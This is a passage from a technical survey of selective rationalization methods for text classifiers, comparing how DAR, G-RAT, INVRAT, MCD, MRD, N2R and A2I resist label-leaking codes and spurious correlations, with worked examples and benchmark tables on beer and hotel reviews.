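where h is an increasing function. It rewards the model for predicting better from the rationale than from the full text. An ideal classifier could never do this, because the text determines the selection. A real network might find a short text easier to classify, but it might also find a code easier.

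Feature matching makes a code harder to learn because the predictor has to reproduce a whole vector. With only two possible masks, the predictor could produce only two vectors, while those of a batch of real reviews would vary much more. But a mask can carry far more than one bit, and DMR also trains the predictor to make the features match, so the predictor could learn to turn a comma into the features of a positive review. InfoCal has a further weakness because it compresses the full-text model's vector to little more than the information needed for the label, so a code has to convey less.

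A classifier trained only on full texts and then frozen provides a stronger check if it receives the rationale itself. It never learned the code shared by the selector and predictor, so its prediction from a lone comma should be uncertain. The selector can't change this by cooperating more closely with the predictor.

### A frozen classifier in DAR

*Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment* builds this check into DAR (discriminatively aligned rationalization), a method from the same research group as FR. The paper addresses "rationale shift", in which the rationale's meaning differs from that of the text but the predictor still predicts the correct label.

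As evidence, the researchers trained RNP on hotel reviews and then gave its predictor the full texts. It recognized 66.4% of the positive reviews for location and 1.0% for service, and it classified every review as negative for cleanliness, although it predicted all three aspects well from rationales. When the researchers trained RNP with five different settings, the predictors that did better on full texts tended to come with better rationales.

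A predictor trained on a tenth of each review could fail on full texts just because it has never received one, so this failure doesn't prove that the rationales were meaningless. However, DAR's predictor also trains only on rationales, and it classified full texts well in most cases, so unfamiliar length alone doesn't always cause failure.

DAR trains a classifier on full texts, freezes it, and then minimizes

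CE(Y, predictor(Z)) + CE(Y, frozen classifier(Z)) + the penalties for length and continuity,

where CE is the cross-entropy. The frozen classifier receives only the rationale, and the selector alone learns from its errors.

Suppose the predictor has learned to associate a comma with a positive label and gives that label a probability of 0.99, while the frozen classifier gives it 0.5. The two losses add up to about 0.70. If both networks give the correct label a probability of 0.9 when they receive "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", the total is about 0.21. RNP uses only the predictor's loss, which is lower for the comma (0.01) than for the phrase (0.11), so it would select the comma.

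The paper's Theorem 1 states that if all the networks reach their optimum, DAR's predictor gives the same output for the rationale and the full text. The proof shows that the frozen classifier gives the same output for both and that the predictor's output matches the classifier's on the rationale. But none of the conditions concerns the predictor's output on the full text, so the conclusion doesn't follow, and the evidence for it is experimental.

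The check also does not rule out some codes. If a rationale contains real evidence plus a cue, the frozen classifier can respond to the evidence while the predictor uses the cue. The selector can also classify the review first and then pick only the evidence that supports its predicted label.

The frozen classifier was not trained on fragments, a problem that random-mask training is meant to reduce. This may explain why selectors that Chang and colleagues trained only against a fixed classifier did worse than RNP on beer reviews. On the palate aspect, these selectors had an F1 of 29.4, while DAR scored 58.2 with rationales of similar length. DAR's second predictor, which is trained on rationales, may account for part of the difference, though the selectors in the two experiments also had different objectives.

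DAR recovered from a predictor trained on first sentences, and it also withstood a selector that started with the first-token code. As that code became stronger, DAR's F1 on palate fell only from 55.7 to 49.7, while RNP's collapsed. But FR did better than DAR at all four strengths, so the frozen classifier gave no advantage over a shared encoder in this test.

### Token scores in G-RAT

*Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability* (Hu and Yu, 2024) gives the selector more specific guidance. Its method, G-RAT, trains a guidance module on full texts alongside the selector and predictor.

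1. The guidance module gives each token a score for its contribution to the prediction. Random noise goes into the scores before the module normalizes them to add up to 1.
2. G-RAT divides each score by the average score and caps the result at 1. These numbers become targets for the selector's probabilities of keeping each token.
3. The guidance module also predicts the label. A Jensen-Shannon term penalizes the difference between this prediction and the predictor's.

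The combined guidance loss is

τ λ_guide L_guide + (1 − τ) λ_match L_match,

where L_guide compares the selector's probabilities with the token targets and L_match compares the two predictions. The weight τ falls steadily from 1 to 0, so training starts with token scores and gradually switches to output matching. After training, users discard the guidance module.

For four tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the targets are 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 1. If all the scores were equal, every target would be 1, so much of the token selection still depends on the length penalty.

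Hu and Yu add the noise to stop the mask from carrying the label. But a selector trained with cross-entropy does best by matching the average target, so much of the noise should cancel out over training. More likely, the protection comes from the scores, which train the selector to favor words that matter to a full-text model.

G-RAT was tested in two situations designed to cause failure. In the first, the predictor was trained beforehand on first sentences. After 20 epochs, G-RAT's F1 was 72.7 on aroma and 59.0 on palate, compared with 70.6 and 52.9 for FR.

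The second test was a harder version of FR's first-token test. They kept the length and continuity penalties while teaching the selector the code, so that the code would look more like one learned in ordinary training. The table shows F1, and a higher threshold means a stronger code.

| Threshold | Aroma, RNP | Aroma, FR | Aroma, G-RAT | Palate, RNP | Palate, FR | Palate, G-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
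| 55 | 61.6 | 69.3 | 74.7 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 62.1 |
| 60 | 62.3 | 71.1 | 74.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 61.5 |
| 65 | 45.9 | 42.8 | 73.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 59.6 |
| 70 | 43.1 | 38.5 | 71.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50.4 |
| 75 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 58.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 80 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

G-RAT withstood much stronger codes than RNP and FR did, but it also collapsed eventually. At the highest threshold, it still classified palate with 86.9% accuracy while keeping 16.4% of the words. Random words would have had an F1 of about 14, so G-RAT must have systematically chosen the wrong part of the review, probably the beginning.

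This test put the guidance module at a disadvantage, because part of it started with the skewed selector's weights. DAR's frozen classifier learned from full texts and did not start with those weights, so it is unclear whether G-RAT would have collapsed if its guidance module had not either.

### Results in ordinary training

The next table compares F1 on the standard beer and hotel reviews. The DMR scores for beer come from the DAR paper, which reran DMR with longer rationales than Huang and colleagues used.

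| Method | Beer appearance | Beer aroma | Beer palate | Hotel location | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 72.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 | 47.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| DMR | 70.7 | 59.3 | 52.0 | 53.1 | 43.3 | 33.7 |
| DAR | 79.8 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 56.0 | 48.4 | 39.5 |
| G-RAT | 84.0 | 76.6 | 65.2 | 57.6 | 46.3 | 39.2 |
| FR | 82.8 | 73.4 | 67.0 | 57.1 | 44.8 | 38.7 |

DAR and G-RAT are clearly better than RNP on most aspects, but not much better than FR, which has no separate full-text classifier. DAR scores higher than FR on three aspects and lower on three. G-RAT scores higher than FR on five, by at most 3.2 points.

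G-RAT's token scores contributed more than its output matching did. Removing the scores lowered aroma F1 from 76.6 to 65.3, while removing output matching lowered it to 69.2. The scores also mattered more on four of the other five aspects. But the version with only output matching still beat Hu and Yu's own run of RNP by 6 to 11 points on the beer reviews. Output matching can evidently help a selector find better words, even though it allows the selector to communicate with the predictor in code.

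Pretrained encoders remain difficult for these methods. On short reviews of beer aroma, Yuan and colleagues found that G-RAT's F1 fell from 52.9 with a one-layer GRU to 38.4 with BERT, a larger drop than RNP's. On appearance, DAR scored 72.8 with BERT, compared with RNP's 20.5, but this was still below the 79.8 DAR reached with a GRU.

### Errors inherited from the full-text model

A full-text classifier learns from the same labels as the selector and predictor, so it can learn the same misleading patterns. If good taste tends to accompany good aroma in the training data, a frozen classifier may predict a high aroma rating from the word "delicious". DAR then reinforces the wrong selection, and G-RAT's token scores may lead the selector to that word.

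Yuan and colleagues tested how easily this happens by training classifiers on one aspect of beer reviews and using them to predict the others. A GRU trained on appearance could also predict aroma and palate. BERT predicted them even better, although the two classifiers were equally good on appearance. The classifiers may have learned to recognize praise in general, in which case they would accept praise for the wrong aspect. A stronger full-text model is therefore not necessarily a better guide. DAR's and G-RAT's main beer results provide little evidence about this problem because they come from reviews with weakened correlations between ratings.

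The same risk applies when a student learns from another selector-predictor pair, as in REKD. Dai and Goebel recommend validating the teacher first, since it may have learned a covert code. They are less concerned about biases in the data. In their example, a model selects a hospital's name from a radiology report as evidence of cancer. They argue that this rationale is useful because people can see what the model learned and know not to trust the prediction. That is true for auditing the model, but if the goal is to find the medical evidence for a diagnosis, a full-text model that relies on the hospital's name will teach the selector to select the name instead of that evidence.

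## Spurious correlations and criteria that resist them

A full-text classifier can't correct a spurious correlation that it has learned. Several methods change the training criterion or use extra information about the data to stop a selector from choosing praise for a beer's taste when the label is the beer's smell rating.

### Why MMI rewards the wrong words

In *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, Liu and colleagues give a numerical example in which a beer's brand is a confounder, a hidden common cause of a review's comments on smell and taste. Half of all beers come from a good brand. Each comment matches the brand's quality 90% of the time, and the smell rating matches the smell comment 90% of the time. As a result, the taste comment matches the smell comment 82% of the time and the smell rating 75.6% of the time.

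The smell comment has 0.53 bits of mutual information with the smell rating, the taste comment has 0.20 bits, and a remark about the color of the bottle has none. A selector that starts with the bottle remark can therefore improve its score by moving to the taste comment.

The smell comment is still the best choice here, so a perfect optimizer would find it. Chang and colleagues give an example in *Invariant Rationalization* where it might not. They divide a review into three features, each either positive or negative:

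- **X₁, the smell comment,** influences the smell rating and matches it 90% of the time.
- **X₂, the overall verdict,** depends on the smell rating and also matches it 90% of the time.
- **X₃, the palate comment,** has no direct link to the rating. It copies X₁ and X₂ when they agree and is random when they disagree, which again makes it match the rating 90% of the time.

All three features have the same mutual information with the rating, so even perfect optimization of MMI would not favor the smell comment. If the overall verdict matched the rating 95% of the time, MMI would favor the verdict.

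A length limit can have a similar effect. If a reviewer writes 30 words about the smell and the selector can keep only three, "a great beer" may carry more information about the rating than any three of those words.

### One predictor that knows the environment and one that doesn't

Chang and colleagues' method, INVRAT, uses extra information about where each text came from. It divides the training data into environments, groups of texts in which features occur at different rates. The environments could be beer brands, for example, because some brands are better at appearance and others at palate. The method assumes that true evidence has the same relationship to the label in every environment, while spurious features don't. Its criterion is

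max I(Y; Z), subject to Y ⊥ E | Z,

where E is the environment and ⊥ means "is independent of". Once the rationale is known, knowing the environment must not help to predict the label.

In the three-feature example, suppose a second environment differs only in that 60% of reviews have positive smell comments, instead of 50%. The smell comment still matches the rating 90% of the time, whether it is positive or negative. But a positive overall verdict now matches the rating 92.6% of the time, and a negative verdict matches it 86.7% of the time. For the palate comment, these figures are 91.2% and 88.3%, so only the smell comment meets the condition.

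INVRAT enforces the condition with three networks. One predictor receives only the rationale and has loss L_i. Another receives the rationale and the environment and has loss L_e. The selector minimizes

L_i + λ h(L_i − L_e),

along with limits on length and continuity, where h is an increasing function. With ideal predictors, L_i is H(Y|Z) and L_e is H(Y|Z, E), so the gap equals the information that the environment adds. It is zero exactly when the condition holds.

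However, the gap can be very small. In the example with 50% and 60% positive smell comments, selecting the overall verdict produces a gap of about 0.001, compared with a loss of about 0.32. Networks trained on a few thousand reviews could easily fail to detect it. The environments need to differ much more for the penalty to have a practical effect.

Chang and colleagues also prove that, if their causal diagram is right and data are unlimited, selecting X₁ gives the lowest loss in the worst possible new environment. In a new environment that resembles the training data, a model that uses spurious features could do just as well.

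### INVRAT's results

The film-review experiment used larger differences. The added comma or full stop matched the label in 90% of reviews in one training environment and 70% in the other, so the gap for the punctuation alone is about 0.03. In the test data, the match rates fell to 10% and 30%. RNP selected the punctuation in 78.2% of test reviews and had an accuracy of 72.3%. INVRAT never selected it and had an accuracy of 87.1%.

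Chang and colleagues used the original beer reviews, whose aspect ratings are correlated. They predicted each aspect's rating from the others and sorted the reviews by prediction error. The quarter with the smallest errors became one environment and the next quarter the other. The table shows rationale F1 for selections of 10, 20 and 30 words.

| Aspect, words kept | RNP | RNP with adversary | INVRAT |
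|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, 10 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 29.4 |
| Appearance, 20 | 12.3 | 14.5 | 53.5 |
| Appearance, 30 | 29.3 | 14.0 | 60.7 |
| Aroma, 10 | 20.3 | 32.6 | 32.4 |
| Aroma, 20 | 34.3 | 35.8 | 42.6 |
| Aroma, 30 | 48.0 | 39.7 | 53.8 |
| Palate, 10 | 21.4 | 10.7 | 24.9 |
| Palate, 20 | 21.6 | 22.6 | 48.0 |
| Palate, 30 | 24.5 | 28.2 | 33.9 |

INVRAT scored highest in every row but one, which a comparison of accuracy alone would not have shown. When the models selected 20 words for the appearance aspect, INVRAT's F1 was 39 points higher than that of the model with an adversary, but its validation accuracy was slightly lower (81.3% versus 82.6%). People who saw only the selected words also guessed the intended aspect most often when INVRAT had selected them.

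All the models benefited from unusually helpful validation data, in which the punctuation in the film reviews was uninformative and the beer reviews came from the half of the data with the weakest correlations. Without such data, it would be harder to choose good settings for INVRAT.

### The need for suitable environments

INVRAT can only detect a spurious feature whose relationship to the label changes between environments. If taste comments predict smell ratings equally well in both, the penalty is zero and the method reduces to MMI. INVRAT would also penalize the smell comment if its true relationship to the label changed between environments, for example if the environments were two websites with different rating standards.

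The beer environments may have this second problem, because Chang and colleagues sorted reviews by how far the target rating was from its predicted value, so a review's environment depends partly on its label. They also needed ratings for the other aspects, which most datasets lack. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applies the method to toxic language detection, which again requires environments where spurious features vary in predictive power.

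Liu and colleagues object that dividing the data into environments this way requires prior knowledge of the spurious features, and that the method handles only those the designer had in mind. They cite a theoretical result that no division is likely to expose every such feature. Their own criteria don't use environments.

### D-separation and the MCD criterion

D-separation is a rule for reading a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. With three nodes, there are three basic patterns:

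- **Chain:** brand → smell comment → smell rating. The brand helps to predict the rating, but not once the smell comment is known.
- **Fork:** taste comment ← brand → smell comment. The two comments are related, but not once the brand is known.
- **Collider:** smell → overall verdict ← taste. If smell and taste have no other connection, they are unrelated until the verdict is known. If a beer that smells bad gets a good verdict, it probably tastes good.

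Knowing the middle node therefore blocks a path through a chain or a fork but opens one through a collider. Knowing an effect of the collider also opens that path. A set of nodes d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them, and the two are then independent given that set.

The path taste comment ← brand → smell comment → smell rating connects the taste comment to the smell rating. Including the smell comment in the rationale blocks this path. Liu and colleagues generalize this in their Theorem 1. If the label has no causal effect on the text, a rationale contains all of the label's direct causes exactly when it d-separates the label from the unselected words.

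This leads to their criterion, minimum conditional dependence (MCD), under which the unselected words should add as little as possible once the rationale is known. The selector minimizes

KL( P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|Z) ),

plus the usual length and continuity penalties. Neither distribution is known, so the predictor learns to classify both full texts and rationales, and its outputs stand in for them.

With ideal predictions, MCD and MMI have the same optimum. The average of the KL divergence that MCD minimizes is then H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X). The selector can't change H(Y|X), so minimizing the divergence means minimizing H(Y|Z), as MMI does. MCD's advantage must therefore come from how it trains the networks. It is in effect a form of output matching, in which the selector learns from predicted probabilities instead of labels and the predictor also trains on full texts.

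The theorem also treats the rationale as a fixed set of features, so MCD, like other output matching, doesn't rule out a label code.

MCD nevertheless did well in the skewed-selector test, which starts from such a code. Its F1 on palate stayed between 61.4 and 63.1 at the three skew strengths tested, while FR's fell to 51.0 at the strongest. MCD also worked with pretrained encoders. On beer appearance with weakened correlations, its F1 rose from 80.1 with a GRU to 85.2 with ELECTRA and 87.1 with BERT. The MCD paper cautions that results with pretrained models depend heavily on the training settings.

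### MRD: judging a selection by what it leaves behind

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, propose a criterion that depends only on the complement. Under maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), the selector maximizes

KL( P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|Xᶜ) ),

where Xᶜ is the text without the selected words. Removing the taste comment shouldn't change the predicted smell rating as long as the smell comment remains, and neither should removing the remark about the bottle. Removing the smell comment should. The next table applies the three criteria to the brand example, in bits.

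| Words selected | MMI (higher is better) | MCD (lower is better) | MRD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell comment | 0.53 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Taste comment | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Remark about the bottle | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |

Only MRD gives the taste comment the same score as the irrelevant remark about the bottle, so a selector that starts with the bottle gains nothing by moving to the taste comment. Liu and colleagues argue that methods like INVRAT can achieve this only by balancing a penalty against MMI. If the penalty is too weak, the taste comment still scores better than the bottle, and if it is too strong, it obscures the difference between the bottle and the smell comment.

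MRD resembles the three-player game without its cooperative predictor. MRD's only predictor trains on full texts and complements but never on rationales, so it can't learn to decode a signal that the selector puts in them. But training doesn't produce a classifier for the rationales, so anyone who wants predictions based only on the selected words has to train one afterward. That classifier could learn to use any pattern in the masks.

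Repetition is another difficulty. If a reviewer praises the smell in two sentences, removing either one may barely change the prediction, so selecting just one would score little better than selecting a sentence about the bottle. The selector would get a clear reward only for selecting both.

The table shows F1 for models that kept about 10% of the words. The beer reviews have correlated ratings, and a dash means no score is available.

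| Method | Beer appearance | Beer aroma | Beer palate | Hotel location | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP, scores in the MCD paper | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 | – | – | – |
| RNP, scores in the MRD paper | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 | 51.4 | 43.1 | 35.6 |
| INVRAT | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 | – | – | – |
| Noise injection | 59.2 | 57.2 | 23.1 | 50.8 | 43.3 | 37.6 |
| MCD | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 44.7 | 35.9 |
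| MRD | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 | 54.4 | 46.3 | 36.6 |

The comparisons with RNP depend heavily on which of its two rows is used. MCD leads RNP on appearance by 40 points against one row and by only 4 against the other. INVRAT beats RNP on all three aspects against the first row and loses on all three against the second. INVRAT's scores come from an earlier paper, so differences in tuning may explain this. RNP's aroma baseline is especially uncertain, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points across five runs.

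MRD's headline 10.4-point improvement over MCD is on the palate aspect. In the other 17 combinations of dataset and rationale length, its lead over MCD ranged from 0.1 to 4.7 points. On hotel cleanliness, noise injection did slightly better than either method.

### N2R: measuring what the predictor uses

MMI can also leave a good rationale incomplete. Suppose a review praises the smell in two sentences, each of which indicates the right label 90% of the time, with independent errors. The first sentence provides 0.53 bits about the label, but the second adds only 0.21, so the selector gains less from including it. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls this diminishing marginal returns.

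To measure the effect, they replaced some of the words in human-marked aroma rationales with random words from the same review, then gave the results to a trained RNP predictor. Once more than about 60% of the words were genuine, adding more improved accuracy and cross-entropy only slowly, but the norm (length) of the encoder's output vector grew at an increasing rate as the rationale became more complete.

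Their method, N2R ("norm to rationale"), uses this norm to train the selector:

- selector: minimize −log ‖Enc(Z)‖₂, plus the length and continuity penalties,
- predictor: minimize the cross-entropy with the true label.

Enc(Z) is the encoder's vector for the rationale. The reasoning is that a trained network's weights respond strongly to inputs in a limited set of directions. Learned features tend to lie in those directions and produce long vectors, while unfamiliar features produce vectors close to zero. A combined version adds the cross-entropy back to the selector's loss, because the norm of Enc(Z) gives a weak signal early in training, when the selector has found few of the right words.

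With about 15% of the words kept, F1 averaged over five runs was:

| Method | Beer appearance | Beer aroma | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 66.5 | 65.8 | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| N2R | 72.7 | 68.7 | 48.6 | 39.8 |
| N2R with cross-entropy | 75.2 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

N2R also outperformed RNP with BERT by about 25 points on both beer aspects and by 4 points on a graph dataset, where the model selects nodes instead of words.

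None of this shows that N2R resists spurious correlations. The norm reflects what the predictor has learned to use, whether or not that is the right evidence. If the predictor relies on taste comments, they should produce long vectors, and N2R would reward the selector for keeping them. The beer training sets are the same size as those in the version with weakened correlations, so the experiments hardly test this case. N2R could also reinforce an early mistake, because a predictor trained mostly on first sentences would presumably respond most strongly to them.

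### Correlations that selection creates

The selector can introduce a spurious correlation even when the dataset has none. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues trace this to the common mistake of treating the predictor's training pairs of rationales and labels as samples from P(Y, Z). The pairs come from P(Y, Z | g), where g is the current selector.

For example, suppose 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews all contain both a comma and a full stop. An untrained selector keeps one of the two marks from each review, with a slight accidental imbalance.

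| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain a full stop | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Selector keeps the full stop | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Selector keeps the comma | 400 | 600 | 40% |

The full stop is unrelated to the label in the original data, but the predictor learns to assign a 60% probability to the positive label when it sees one. Joint training can then amplify this imbalance into a code for the label.

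Liu and colleagues' method, A2I ("attack to inspection and instruction"), adds a second selector, an attacker that picks words Z_A that lead the predictor to a wrong label. In this example, the attacker would pick full stops from negative reviews and commas from positive ones, and would succeed every time. Real evidence is harder to exploit, because a negative review may contain no praise for the attacker to pick.

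The predictor then receives an instruction to treat the attacker's words as uninformative. With two classes, the losses are:

- attacker: minimize CE(wrong label, predictor(Z_A)),
- selector: minimize CE(Y, predictor(Z)), plus the length and continuity penalties,
- predictor: minimize CE(Y, predictor(Z)) + CE((0.5, 0.5), predictor(Z_A)).

In the example, the predictor now receives 1,000 full stops from the selector, 600 of them from positive reviews, and another 1,000 from the attacker with a target of 50%. The best prediction for a full stop falls from 60% to (600 + 500) / 2,000, or 55%. In a positive review, the selector's gain in cross-entropy from keeping the full stop instead of the comma falls from 0.41 to 0.20, which makes it easier for real evidence to offer a larger gain.

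The instruction could also harm real evidence, since a negative review may contain some praise for the attacker to pick. Liu and colleagues calculate how confident the predictor remains. If a phrase is available in a share P₁ of positive reviews and P₂ of negative ones, and both selectors use it whenever they can, the predictor gives it a positive probability of

1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂).

This is at least 75% if the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. For a word like "gorgeous", found in 40% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, it is 94%.

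However, the same formula applies to a full stop. When P₁ and P₂ both equal 1, the predictor still gives it a 75% probability of being positive, so a fully developed code would still produce correct predictions. In CAR, a perfect opponent would lower this probability to 50%. A2I doesn't eliminate the code, but makes it less attractive than "gorgeous": the code's cross-entropy is 0.29, compared with 0.06 for "gorgeous" where the word appears.

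The experiments support the method, with some reservations. The attacker usually fooled RNP's predictor, but its success rate fell to about 50% when the predictor received the instruction. The instruction trains the predictor to do roughly this, so the drop isn't separate evidence of better rationales. On the beer reviews with weakened correlations, A2I raised F1 in all nine combinations of aspect and length, by 0.9 to 9.0 points for RNP and 1.8 to 6.9 for FR. With BERT, it raised FR's F1 by 2.4 to 7.2 points.

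These text results all come from a single random seed. When the same research group averaged five seeds in *Breaking Free from MMI*, A2I beat RNP by only 0.3 to 1.8 points on four datasets. The large gain on hotel service, from 33.5 to 47.1, also depends on a weak baseline, since RNP scored 43.1 on that task in the MRD experiments with rationales of similar length. Liu and colleagues measured only how much A2I's rationales overlap with human annotations. An independent evaluator could show whether those rationales contain fewer codes.

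### Assumptions about cause and effect

The criteria rest on different assumptions, and the main experiments don't always test them.

| Criterion | Main assumption | Beer reviews used |
|---|---|---|
| INVRAT | Only true evidence has the same relationship to the label in every environment | Correlated ratings |
| MCD and MRD | The label has no causal effect on the text | Correlated ratings in the main tests |
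| N2R | The predictor responds most strongly to the true evidence | Weakened correlations |
| A2I | The main problem is correlation created by selection | Weakened correlations |

The assumption behind MCD and MRD is questionable for beer reviews. Both papers describe annotators who assign the label after reading the relevant comments. But on BeerAdvocate, the reviewers who write the text also give the ratings, and their experience of the beer probably causes both. A comment on smell records that experience imperfectly, so a comment on taste might still help predict the smell rating even when the smell comment is known. In that case, the smell comment doesn't d-separate the smell rating from the rest of the review.

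The overall verdict poses a similar problem if the smell rating influences it, as in Chang and colleagues' three-feature example. In that example, MRD correctly gives the palate comment a score of zero, but it gives the smell comment and the overall verdict equal scores. MCD, like MMI, can't distinguish any of the three, but INVRAT can if it has suitable environments.

Beer reviews with correlated ratings can still test whether a method avoids comments on the wrong aspect, because annotators marked the sentences about each aspect, but they can't establish what caused a rating. The hotel reviews are a weaker test. The MCD paper describes them as having less correlation between features, although the MRD paper uses them as data rich in spurious correlations. A low F1 could also come from selecting irrelevant words instead of words about the wrong aspect. Counting how many selected words fall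 in sentences about other aspects would show which of these happened.

### Large language models as rationale extractors

The papers on A2I and N2R both compare their methods with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model from Meta. Their Llama scores are identical on the four datasets they share, so this is a single experiment reported twice. The researchers either gave Llama two worked examples in the prompt or fine-tuned it using only the classification labels. The table shows rationale F1, with the combination of FR and A2I selecting about 10% of the words and N2R about 15%.

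| Dataset | Llama, two examples | Llama, fine-tuned | FR with A2I | N2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 15.7 | 60.2 | 57.7 | 72.7 |
| Beer aroma | 20.6 | 59.8 | 66.9 | 68.7 |
| Beer palate | 16.4 | 50.4 | 62.6 | – |
| Hotel location | 51.6 | 46.8 | 57.3 | – |
| Hotel service | 48.3 | 53.3 | 47.7 | 48.6 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 41.1 | 39.9 | 39.4 | 39.8 |

The specialized methods did better on most of the beer comparisons, while Llama matched or beat them on hotel service and cleanliness. Length affects these scores, because Llama could select any amount of text. On beer appearance, 86.3% of the words the fine-tuned model selected were in the annotated text, but they covered only 46.2% of it. When FR with A2I kept about 20% of the words, its F1 on appearance rose to 82.7.

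Given two examples, Llama sometimes chose the wrong aspect. When asked to explain the appearance rating in one review, it quoted "nice bitter dry aftertaste" and "overall, a good beer". A spurious correlation would favor such words, but Llama hadn't trained on these ratings for the test. It may have looked for praise of any kind. Its replies didn't always follow the required format, so the researchers used GPT-3.5 to extract the quoted words. After fine-tuning, about half of its replies on two hotel datasets didn't state a class, so the researchers didn't report its accuracy.

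Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current models, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a language model can now find the relevant words. RNP guarantees that its predictor sees only the selected words. Even a stronger language model would not provide this guarantee if it classified the full review and then quoted from it, because words outside the quotation could have affected its answer.
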